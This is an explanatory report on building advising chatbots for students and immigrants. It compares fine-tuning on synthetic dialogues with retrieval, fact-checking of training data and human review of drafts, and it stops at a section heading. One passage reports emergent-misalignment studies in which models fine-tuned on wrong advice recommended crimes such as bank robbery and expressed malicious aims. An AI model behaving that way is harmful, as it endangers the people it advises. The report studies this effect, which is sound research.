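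A model of this size, compressed to four bits per weight, can also run on a single modest processor. A college could therefore keep students' questions on its own computers and pay no outside company for each answer. With synthetic dialogues, the college also doesn't need to train the model on real emails, which contain personal details.

The third reason is consistent format. In the first version of Hosen's paper, 95% of the fine-tuned model's replies followed the required layout of headings and lists. Advisers may want every reply to cover requirements, documents and deadlines in the same order, and a few thousand examples can teach a model to do this.

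### Closer to Gemini, further from the rules

That first version described the dialogues as human conversations and reported 92% accuracy in the adviser's recommendations. In a revised version, Hosen states that Gemini wrote all the dialogues and reports a much less favourable comparison.

For this comparison, Hosen drew 50 questions at random from 402 dialogues kept out of the training. Mistral 7B answered each one with and without the adapter, under identical settings. Hosen compared the answers with Gemini's using BERTScore and the word-sequence measure ROUGE-L. A Claude model then graded the answers without being told which version had written them.

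| Measure | Original Mistral | Fine-tuned | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.098 | 0.161 | +0.063 (0.047 to 0.079) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.194 | 0.213 | +0.019 (0.010 to 0.028) |
| Judged accuracy, 0 to 3 | 2.14 | 1.74 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.18) |
| Judged helpfulness, 0 to 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 | −0.32 (−0.52 to −0.12) |

The judge preferred the original model's answer on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned model's on 18%, with ties on the rest. The training did make the model write more like Gemini, and someone who looked only at BERTScore would have concluded that it had worked.

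The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions, and the original model scored higher on 16 of them. If each model were equally likely to score higher on each question, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 760 tests. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but a biased judge could still explain it.

Hosen then checked the most sensitive of these disagreements against government, university and scholarship pages, and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model and none by the original. Refusals don't explain the difference, since the original declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model on one.

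### Four errors and their likely origin

Hosen looked for similar mistakes in the training dialogues and found one for each error.

| Subject | Fine-tuned model's error | What the sources support | Related training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit GRE scores | The school requires the MCAT, not the GRE | Invented requirements for a master's in data science there, which doesn't exist |
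| Health care in Australia | International students can join Medicare after at least six months | They generally can't, and must hold private student cover | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford | Admission steps for the degree | Stanford has no such degree | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford" |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Several named scholarships, with no evidence that they exist | Such scholarships are uncommon | Commonwealth Scholarships open to Brazilians, though Brazil is not a member |

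The Medicare error could be the most costly. A student who believed it might go without the insurance that the visa requires.

It is also the best match, because the training answer and the model's answer share the false idea that students qualify after living in Australia for long enough, and differ only in the number of months. The other matches are weaker. Training on invented requirements for a data science degree wouldn't obviously lead a model to say that medical applicants need the GRE. The Oxford example is barely an error, because Oxford's medical degree, the BM BCh, does include a Bachelor of Medicine.

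Matches like these would also be easy to find by chance if the training data contained many errors, as it seems to. Hosen used a judge model from the same family to check 40 randomly chosen training answers, and contested claims were compared against outside sources. Eleven answers (27.5%) contained clearly false or fabricated claims, with a 95% interval of 16% to 43%. Including less certain errors raised the count to 16 answers (40%), with an interval of 26% to 55%. These intervals are wide, but even an error rate of 16% would mean hundreds of faulty answers in the training data.

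Newer synthetic text seems to contain fewer errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sampled 10,000 documents from each of two synthetic collections and used a language model to classify them as true or false. The paper reports factual errors in 15.1% and 8.7% of the documents. The shares are about 23% and 13% if documents the model could not classify are excluded. These were general documents rather than advising dialogues, so the comparison with Hosen's figures is rough.

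### How much the trial can prove

The original Mistral may still have made mistakes, despite the four-to-none result. Its average accuracy score was only 2.14 out of 3. Hosen audited only answers where the judge scored the two models differently, so the audit could have missed a false claim that both models made. This selection also means the audit isn't fully independent of the judge.

That judge was a single model that graded each answer once. Hosen planned for two people to score the answers but did not complete this step. Hosen also trained the adviser only once, and another run on the same dialogues might have produced a somewhat better or worse one.

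The test questions came from the same templates as the training data, which can produce unlikely questions, such as a Brazilian asking about scholarships in Bangladesh. A test on real emails might show a smaller gap, or a larger one if the emails covered rules that Gemini got wrong especially often.

Hosen proposes, but did not run, the most informative experiment, which would compare the two models separately on questions whose closest training examples are correct and on questions whose closest examples are wrong. If fine-tuning increased errors only in the second group, the data would be the cause. If it increased errors in both, the training itself would be causing some of them. Without having run it, Hosen attributes the drop in accuracy to the data and not to the method. Other experiments give reason to doubt this, because they show that training on true facts can also make a model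 less accurate.

### Answers tied to a source

Every answer in ImmigrationQA was written from a source document, which avoids the most obvious fault in Hosen's dialogues. Shportun collected 10,056 documents on U.S. immigration and cut them into passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote questions and answers from each passage and had to support each answer with a quotation of up to 200 characters. This produced 17,058 usable pairs. They are single questions with short answers, about 24 tokens on average, rather than conversations.

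The check on these answers was weak, because a filter removed an answer only if it shared no words with its quotation. "You do not need a visa" would pass against "You need a visa", because four of the words match. The filter removed 22 pairs, about one in 780, but that count is little indication of how many of the rest were wrong. Shportun acknowledges that an answer can pass even if its quotation doesn't support it. The sources also varied in authority, and slightly more than half of the training pairs came from secondary collections instead of primary official documents.

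Shportun fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion parameters, and tested it on 101 questions. The judge gave each answer 0 to 3 points.

| Model | Mean score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.85 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 1.08 | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, not fine-tuned | 1.52 | 24.8% |

The two Llama models differ in size and generation, so the difference between 0.85 and 1.08 does not measure the effect of fine-tuning. Measuring that effect would require a score for Llama 3.2 3B before fine-tuning, rather than for the larger 8B model that Shportun calls the "same-family base". If the 3B model scores below the 8B model before fine-tuning, as its size suggests, fine-tuning achieved more than the table shows.

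Another problem is that Claude wrote the reference answers, graded all three models and was one of the three. The paper says that no evaluated model wrote the reference answers, but Claude did. Claude's own score is therefore probably too high, and the grading may also favour the fine-tuned Llama, which learned from thousands of answers in Claude's style.

The low scores partly reflect the questions, some of which would be hard for any model to answer without the source passage. One asks what majority the Senate needs to waive "paragraph (1)", without naming the law. At least one score was too high. The judge gave full marks to an answer saying that the immigration service "will not accept" a form with pages from different editions, although the reference says only that it "may reject" one.

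The fine-tuned model gained most on travel documents, where its mean rose to 2.17 from the larger model's 1.17. It scored lower than the larger model in four areas:

- asylum: 1.00 against 1.13
- admissibility: 1.00 against 1.13
- removal (deportation): 0.75 against 1.00
- humanitarian cases: 0.50 against 0.75

Each area has eight questions, so these losses total six points across 32 answers, which is too little evidence to establish that fine-tuning does harm in those areas.

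More training pairs did not bring larger gains. Travel documents had only 246 pairs, the fewest of any subject, while asylum had 5,672. Shportun suggests that training helps with concrete procedures and that the larger model is better at legal reasoning with several steps. In one answer that fits this explanation, the fine-tuned model said that an officer should approve the application once the applicant has proved extreme hardship. In fact, the officer must still weigh all the circumstances and decide whether to grant the waiver.

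### Why true facts can also do harm

The older explanation for results like Hosen's is that a small model copies a larger one's style more easily than its knowledge. Hosen takes this from a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues on imitating commercial models. A dialogue shows how a confident adviser sounds but contains only a tiny part of what a good adviser needs to know, so the model can end up using that tone on questions where it has no facts. Hosen's scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

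A second explanation concerns facts that are new to the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested it in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using simple questions such as which country a place is in. They asked a small Qwen model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time, and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, all true, and tested it on other facts it had known before training.

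Accuracy on those other facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy fell more, from 64% to 43%, on facts that the model had previously answered correctly only some of the time. Many visa rules may well be in this group.

LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights, gave the old facts slight protection. Final accuracy was 81% to 83% with LoRA, compared with 78% when all the weights could change.

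The damage seems to come from overlap between names. Kaplan and colleagues invented places such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which countries they were in. With a million such places, accuracy on real ones dropped by 39 percentage points. With a million random codes instead of names, it dropped by no more than four. Their mathematical account of a single training step amounts to this:

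change in an old fact ≈ learning rate × push toward the new answer × overlap between the two names

Overlap here is the similarity between the lists of numbers that represent the names inside the model. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes a little more likely to place Milan in Greece. Universities and degree programmes often have very similar names, so training on one programme's rules could disturb what the model has stored about another's. The experiment covered places and works of art, so this is an inference.

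Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts matters as much as the amount. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a model some of the biographies before fine-tuning it. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. A small share of new examples did much less harm when mixed with known ones.

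After training on new facts, the model also attended less to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. This might explain the Harvard error. A model that relies more on "graduate admission requirements" than on "Harvard Medical School" could easily answer with the GRE, a common requirement elsewhere. This is only a guess, because Hosen did not examine the model's attention.

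It is unclear how much of Hosen's result comes from new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saw the damage begin after one or two passes through the training data, and Hosen used three. Dang and colleagues found severe damage after three passes, but they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. Hosen's false training answers are enough to explain the four errors on their own, but removing those answers might not fully restore the original model's accuracy.

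### When bad advice changes more than the advice

Training a model on wrong answers can also affect how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 deliberately wrong answers in each of several fields, including education, careers and law. The resulting models sometimes recommended crimes or expressed malicious aims. One, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not behave this way.

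The same thing happens in small open models trained with LoRA. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 wrong answers about careers. The model then answered a set of questions chosen to reveal misalignment, and a judge rated about 45% of its replies as harmful or malicious. Training on a random 5% of the wrong answers, about 300, produced a similar rate.

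In those experiments all the answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that making 25% of the health advice subtly wrong was enough to produce a mild effect. Hosen's estimated error rate is higher, but Gemini's mistakes were accidental and scattered through otherwise sensible advice, which may make a difference. Hosen didn't test for this kind of behaviour, but anyone who plans to deploy such a model should. The effect is at least easy to reverse. About 120 correct examples almost eliminated it in GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code.

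The study that tried to find a safe percentage of wrong answers in training data is unreliable. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically reduces performance in the subject, but in the results section they call the effect insignificant. GPT-4o without fine-tuning beat nearly all the fine-tuned versions, with 96% to 100% of its answers correct in each field. They also used this model as the "100% correct" point in their graphs, so they never tested fine-tuning on entirely correct data.

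### What a fact-checked set would need

Checking should begin before a model writes any dialogues. The program could fill its templates only with degrees from official catalogues and scholarships from official lists. It should also deliberately include some impossible combinations, such as a Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, with a reply explaining that the university has no such degree. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a large synthetic training set built from Wikipedia articles, in which 20% of the question-and-answer examples are meant to teach a model to refuse, correct the question or hedge. The paper argues that without these examples, a model learns that every question has a confident answer.

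Each reply then needs a dated official passage, a check that the passage supports every claim, and a second check for missing conditions. Hosen's training set contains roughly 5,900 adviser replies. If each makes ten claims and a person needs one minute per claim, checking the claims against the passages would take nearly 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, and would cost far more than the training.

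It would take less work to verify a table of facts once and have the model write its dialogues only from that table. People could then check a random sample for distortions and omissions. If they found no faulty replies among 300, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Hosen's sample of 40 was too small to support that claim, even if all 40 had been correct.

The table would also help when rules change. If every dialogue is linked to the facts it uses, the university can replace the dialogues that mention an old fee and train a new adapter for a few dollars. Until it does, the model will probably keep giving the old fee.

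Even perfectly accurate dialogues might not make a model's answers more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways of training models to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. Training Llama 2 on correct plot summaries from Wikipedia reduced the share of supported claims in its own summaries from 47% to 26%.

With Mistral 7B and biographies, training on Wikipedia text did help, raising the share from 30% to 55%. Training on the model's own biographies raised it to 70% when a program first removed claims that Wikipedia did not support. The share rose to 77% when claims were instead removed using a small classifier, which used the model's internal activity to predict whether each claim was true. This fits the finding that unfamiliar facts do harm, because a model's own text contains few facts that are new to it.

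The gain in accuracy came with a loss of information. The original Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, while the best version made 10 or 11 and declined 29% of the requests. Multiplying the averages gives a drop in false claims from about 44 per answer to fewer than three, but also a drop in true claims from about 19 to eight. A visa answer shortened in this way might contain no hallucinations but omit the condition that decides the case.

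Mixing in facts that the model already answers correctly, some of them near the end of training, may help. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, a small number of known facts at that stage repaired much of the damage. The test questions should come from real students, with reference answers from official pages. Hosen and Shportun both tested on material from the same generator as their training data, so their tests had the same gaps as that data.

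### The case for fine-tuning

Hosen's trial is good evidence against training on unchecked text from a weak model, but much weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general. A university could avoid the trial's three problems: Gemini 1.0 Pro is several generations old, the templates produced degrees that don't exist, and nobody corrected the answers.

*It's All Training* links every factual example in its synthetic data to a Wikipedia passage and rewrites each passage about 100 times as different questions and answers. A model with 600 million parameters, trained only on this data, came within 0.7 points of the similar-sized Qwen3 0.6B on open-ended tasks, although Qwen had trained on far more text. The paper also reports that the method improved a model for telecommunications, a specialist subject like advising. However, its models were trained from scratch, with 16 high-end processors for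 the larger ones, so a college that adds an adapter to an existing model can't assume the same benefits.

Self-distillation can also limit the damage that new facts do. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. During the rest of the training, they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. This reduced the forgetting of old facts from about 15 percentage points to two, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts.

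They also tried updating only the attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The small Qwen model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. On ordinary instruction data, this improved the model's replies somewhat less than full training did but preserved more of its factual accuracy.

That result suggests using synthetic dialogues only to teach a model how to advise, and keeping the rules in a source that staff can update. The dialogues could show an adviser asking for the student's nationality before answering a visa question, putting the deciding condition in the first sentence, or naming the office that can settle a doubtful case. These habits remain valid when a fee changes, and examples of them need far less fact-checking than examples full of scores and deadlines. A small model trained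 this way could still run on a college's own computer. Neither Hosen nor Shportun tried this approach, so its effect on real advising questions is unknown.

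## Which works better on the same questions, retrieval or fine-tuning?

In the one experiment that tested both on real admissions inquiries, retrieval was far better at dates and links, the two were about equal on other facts, and combining them worked best overall. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Virabyan, 2026) tested them as ways to draft replies for staff to edit and send at Russia's Higher School of Economics (HSE). Its admissions office gets more than 2,000 inquiries a day in the application season.

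For fine-tuning, the large model DeepSeek R1 turned the university's regulations, web pages and frequently asked questions into about 8,000 question-answer pairs. Virabyan then trained an adapter for Gemma 9B on them. For retrieval, a program searched the original documents and gave the model the three passages closest to each question. Two team members graded four systems' replies to 210 past inquiries.

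In the table, fact recall is the percentage of correct facts that the replies included. Precise-data recall covers details such as dates and web addresses. The last column gives admissions employees' ratings, from 1 to 10.

| System | Fact recall | Precise-data recall | Staff satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22.3% | 25.6% | 3.2 |
| Retrieval | 75.1% | 91.4% | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.7% | 48.3% | 7.9 |
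| Both | 92.7% | 88.3% | 8.9 |

Fine-tuning alone missed more than half of the dates and links. A deadline or web address has to be exact, while a general rule can be worded correctly in many ways. On general facts, the 2.4-point gap between retrieval and fine-tuning is too small, with 210 inquiries, to show that either works better.

Adding fine-tuning to retrieval seems to cost three points on precise data, but this is probably chance. If all 210 inquiries count and the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

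√(0.914 × 0.086 ÷ 210 + 0.883 × 0.117 ÷ 210) ≈ 0.029

The true difference could then be anywhere from a loss of nine points to a gain of three. The 17.6-point gain on general facts is about five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Both calculations are rough. Because 88.3% of 210 is 185.4, not a whole number, the team must have counted something smaller than whole inquiries or averaged several scores. The paper also doesn't give the number of inquiries that asked for a date or link, and a smaller number would widen the margin.

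Virabyan attributes the combination's success to a better understanding of admissions questions and of the retrieved passages. A simpler explanation is that the combined system has two places to find each fact. Retrieval missed 24.9% of the general facts and fine-tuning missed 27.3%. If these misses were unrelated, a system using both would miss 0.249 × 0.273 = 6.8%, for a recall of 93.2%, which is close to the actual 92.7%.

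The match may be a coincidence, but the two explanations have different practical consequences. If the facts that the search missed come from the weights, they will go out of date, and a search that returned more than three passages might find them without any training. The same calculation predicts 95.6% for dates and links, but the observed figure was 88.3%, so the weights seem to have added nothing for those questions.

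### Weak points in the HSE experiment

The paper doesn't identify the plain model, which it labels "Baseline GPT", or the model used in the retrieval-only system. If the retrieval-only system didn't use Gemma 9B, the gain from adding fine-tuning also includes the effect of switching models.

The test questions may also overlap with the training material. They came from historical records, and one paragraph of the paper lists past staff replies among the source data, so the fine-tuned model could have trained on the university's own answers to some of them. The next paragraph describes the same collection without staff replies. DeepSeek's task description mentions only regulations, web content and frequently asked questions, which makes overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

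Neither recall measure counts invented statements, so a reply with every correct fact and one scholarship that doesn't exist would score 100%. The HSE results therefore can't show whether fine-tuning made inventions more common. This is a serious gap, because confident inventions were the main problem with Hosen's fine-tuned adviser.

The staff ratings also call for caution. Employees rated fine-tuning alone slightly above retrieval, although it missed far more dates and links. They may have liked its tone, or the 0.4-point difference may be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't report how many employees took part. The graders also recorded whether they would have sent each reply as it was, with edits, or not at all. The paper doesn't report those ratings, which would have been more useful than the satisfaction score. It also has no data on what happened to applicants.

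### Do other fields agree?

The nearest equivalent is a comparison at the carmaker BMW, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026). It tested four models, each in the same four versions as at HSE, on questions about car manuals and internal quality reports. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. But on the 1,417 test questions about the manuals, adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference for either of the two Llama models, which conflicts with the large gain from the combination at HSE. One possible reason is that the manuals' sections are short (about 107 tokens each) and probably hold a complete answer more often than a fragment of admissions regulations does.

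*Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2025), which tests models on questions about academia, supports HSE's findings. In its tests, a fine-tuned model with retrieval had the best precision and recall.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result in favour of fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which were not in the training data of the three older models they tested, each with about seven billion parameters. The models scored 28% to 33% with neither method, 65% to 75% with retrieval, and 81% to 88% after fine-tuning on questions and answers.

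This advantage may not carry over to advising. DeepSeek wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so many test questions probably asked about facts already covered in training. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer that only chose among four options, which students asking for advice don't supply. Such a layer can learn the question writers' habits, such as a tendency to make the correct option the longest. When Yang and colleagues trained the models on the raw text of the articles instead, scores reached only 32% to 39%, so seeing the facts was not enough.

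Fine-tuning also did better than retrieval on medical exam questions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a version that Google had trained further on medical material. Gemma answered 46.4% of 1,273 questions correctly without retrieval and 47.3% with it. MedGemma scored 53.3% without retrieval and 51.4% with it. Retrieval did not change either model's score by a statistically significant amount.

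Buskila points out that most of these questions require a diagnosis from several findings, and that the searched texts were explanations from a different exam. An admissions office is better placed because its documents contain the rule that decides the answer. The medical result is more relevant to applying that rule to a particular person, where having the right page may not be enough.

These studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Retrieval works better than fine-tuning when the source documents contain the answer and the model has to write it out, as with most questions about fees, deadlines and required documents. The evidence on combining retrieval with fine-tuning is mixed.

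### What it costs to correct a changed rule

An operator can update a retrieval system by replacing the old page and indexing the new text, but updating a fine-tuned model requires writing new examples, training again and testing the result. The table compares the costs for GPT-4o and the car manuals, using the prices and text lengths in Sturm and colleagues' paper.

| Cost | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
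|---|---|---|
| Processing all the manuals again | $0.02 | $13 |
| Hosting the custom model | none | $1.70 an hour |
| Model use per question | $0.0046 | $0.0012 |

Retrieval costs more per question because the retrieved passages make each prompt longer. At these prices, fine-tuning becomes cheaper only above about 500 questions an hour. HSE's 2,000 questions a day average 83 an hour. A university that runs a small model on its own computer would get a different result.

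Wrong answers matter more than any of these amounts. Sturm and colleagues include the user's time in their calculation. If the user checks each answer and finds the information another way when it is wrong, the average cost is:

model cost + checking cost + (1 − accuracy) × cost of finding the answer by hand

They assume that checking an answer costs $0.10 and finding it by hand costs $1. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% then saves $0.15 per question, more than 30 times the model cost of an answer with retrieval. The formula assumes that users notice every wrong answer. Visa applicants often can't, so accuracy is worth even more to them.

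A $13 training run may also fail to correct the model's answer for every way of asking about the rule. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to teach five models new and changed facts. When questions were asked in a different way, the models averaged 37% correct on new facts and 19% on changed ones. Those models are old, and the averages include two Gemini models that learned almost nothing.

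In one of their examples, they taught GPT-4o that the minimum age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for healthy adults. The model gave 75 when asked for the age, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. A chatbot could make the same mistake with the Canadian study permit by stating the new required amount correctly and then telling a student who has only the old amount that it is enough.

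*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests that developers can partly fix a model's failure to recall a fact it has learned when the request takes a different form. In its experiments, a small amount of training on other kinds of request improved recall, even for facts the model had never seen in that form. A university that fine-tunes a model would therefore need to test each changed rule with both direct questions and individual cases.

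A comparison of the two methods would also need to retest rules that had not changed. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on false replacements for known facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France, then asked about other facts linked to these through shared people, places or things. After the training, the models gave wrong answers on about 36% of the linked facts they had previously known. The rate was 64% when the names involved were nearly identical, as the names of degree programmes often are. Facts about widely mentioned subjects were the most vulnerable.

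Replacing a true fact with a false one may do more damage than updating a fee, because it contradicts more of what the model has learned. The damage occurred even though the extra training data included 400 unrelated factual questions meant to protect other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by penalising changes in the model's answers about a small set of popular facts.

Laws can change too often for such a cycle. *GAIus* (2025), a paper on a legal assistant, estimates that a model covering many legal acts might need fine-tuning every few days.

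Replacing a document doesn't always correct the answer either. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) replaced the facts about 400 subjects, such as people and places, with those of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might be given London's population. Fine-tuning took hundreds of training steps to absorb the changes. A four-billion-parameter model given the new facts in its prompt used them correctly 87.3% of the time without further training. This fell to 77.8% for the best-known quarter of subjects, apparently because the model often used facts from its earlier training instead.

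### Training the procedure and retrieving the facts

Virabyan proposes using fine-tuning for broad, stable knowledge and retrieval for details that change, such as dates and links. The HSE results support using retrieval for changing details. Using fine-tuning for stable knowledge is riskier because nobody can be sure which rules will stay the same. Canada's C$10,000 requirement had been stable for about two decades before it more than doubled. Crespin and colleagues' results suggest that a model is also most likely to keep using this kind of long-standing rule after it has received the new one.

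The results of Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only advising skills would be safer, but the training examples need to include documents, or the model may learn to neglect them. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common training sets depended on supplied text, and argues that models trained on these sets learn to give such text less weight. By contrast, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that fine-tuning made a model less likely to stick to a wrong answer from memory when a document contradicted it.

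The content of the training examples probably explains the difference. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model on passages that contradict its earlier training, so that it learns to follow the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another method, RAFT, which trains a model on questions accompanied by one useful document and several distracting ones, with answers that quote the useful one. Virabyan mentions no passages in the HSE training pairs, so those pairs may have taught the model facts and style but not how to use retrieved text.

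KARLA is a stricter version of the same idea. As the model writes a sentence, it generates a special token for the kind of fact that comes next, such as a population. The program then looks up the value in a database and inserts it. Training excludes the inserted values from the loss, so the model gets no direct reward for memorising them. In the test with swapped facts, this model was right 96.1% of the time without retraining, and 95.6% for the best-known subjects. The method would suit tuition fees and deadlines, which fit easily into a database. It would suit a visa rule with several exceptions less well, and adding a new kind of fact requires more training.

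Models can also learn to select rules stored outside their weights. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test from millions of invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". Some questions required up to eight rules, or a chain of four steps in which each conclusion triggered the next rule. They left the original model almost unchanged and trained added components to search the rules again at each step. This raised average accuracy by up to 19 points over other methods. Real admissions rules are longer and vaguer, so the gain could be smaller.

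Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) keep official procedures outside the language model. In *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, they write the procedures as rules that a program can execute, and use the model only to interpret questions and phrase replies. One of their examples is Denmark's supplementary grant for students with disabilities. If applicants ignore a request for more information, the agency will decide without it, which often means rejection. This is explained on page 14 of a 21-page guideline. The program tracks each case and lists the student's reply as an outstanding obligation once the agency has asked for medical information and set a deadline.

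When the procedure changes, staff edit the affected rule without retraining anything. Translating the guideline into rules takes the most work, and Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that this has kept earlier systems of this kind from spreading. The language model can still misinterpret what a student has written. The grant system is unfinished, but the approach seems most worthwhile for a few procedures in which a student can lose the grant by missing one step.

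## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

The remedy institutions most often promise is to have a person check an AI's draft before it goes out, but reviewers can miss most of the errors. In an experiment described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty ones. Nobody seems to have run the same test on visa or admissions advisers, so the best evidence comes from medicine and benefits offices.

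Staff can also check at other stages, and each check stops different errors.

| What a person checks | Errors this can stop | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Outdated or contradictory rules, before they reach any answer | Inventions, omissions and misapplied rules that come from the model |
| Training data | False facts that a fine-tuned model would learn | Rules that change after training, and errors the model already made |
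| Drafts before sending | In principle, any error | Whatever the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Past conversations | Repeats of the same error | The original answer, which the student already has |
| Questions passed to staff | Guesses where the system knows it lacks an answer | Confident wrong answers, which staff never see |

Correcting a source document or training example is efficient because it affects every later answer. Reading past conversations shows operators what to correct. The Government Digital Service says that systematically reading GOV.UK Chat's logs and failures is central to finding its problems. Passing questions to staff works only as well as the system declines to answer the questions it should not answer. Checking drafts before they are sent is the only way to stop an individual wrong answer that the system treats as good.

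### AdvisorX

*AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic-advising chatbot that sends every draft answer to a human adviser. When a student writes, the program adds any academic details to the student's profile, rewrites the message as a complete question and filters out unrelated topics. It then searches university documents, a course database or the web, or asks the student for missing details. One model writes the draft and another checks it for hallucinations and proper citations.

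The adviser receives a detailed answer, a one-line summary, a list of sources and a private note about anything missing. If the draft uses the student's profile, the adviser also sees the date of that information. The adviser can edit the draft before copying it into the chat.

Eight advisers from one computer science department tried the system on four prepared questions. Five rated its usefulness 4 out of 5, and the others gave it 3. They rated their willingness to let the AI handle each question, also out of 5:

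- 4.12 when a university document answered it directly
- 3.88 when no source answered it
- 3.62 when the answer depended on the student's own record
- 2.88 when the student might fail a course

In the last case, most advisers thought the draft was accurate but still wanted to talk to the student. One wanted to find out what had gone wrong that semester before explaining any rules. That conversation might reveal facts that change the answer, and checking the draft against a document would not reveal them.

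The trial doesn't show how many errors advisers catch, because its accuracy ratings are the advisers' own impressions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the faculty members among them knew the detailed policies less well. Staff at the Higher School of Economics gave slightly higher ratings to the system that missed more dates and links, so staff approval is weak evidence of accuracy.

Some advisers called a draft incorrect because it contained words such as "may", even though the private note explained the uncertainty. When no source had the answer, they preferred the system to decline to answer. They also worried about workload, and one said that if every response needed verification, "it didn't help me at all".

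### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has an AI assistant called Caddy for its advisers. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it works. An adviser types in a client's problem, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor then approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. According to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the answer only if it is approved. If it is rejected, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead. The adviser then explains the answer to the client.

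In a pilot at six local offices, supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and the response time fell from ten minutes to four. The British government's summary of the randomised trial, *Caddy*, reports that advisers with access were twice as likely to feel confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

Stanford Justice Innovation writes that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten, but that figure is the share of drafts that supervisors approved, including any with errors they missed. To measure accuracy, someone else would have to check a sample of the approved answers against the rules. The advisers' confidence doesn't measure accuracy either, since people can be confident in wrong advice.

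Supervisors also became a bottleneck. Citizens Advice is considering letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, and building a bank of vetted answers that need no further review. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), on an experiment at England's Department for Education, suggests why experience matters. It concludes that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers, and that the tool saves no time on simple questions staff can answer from memory. Staff therefore have the most to gain from it on unfamiliar questions, where they are least able to spot a mistake.

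### Do reviewers notice wrong answers?

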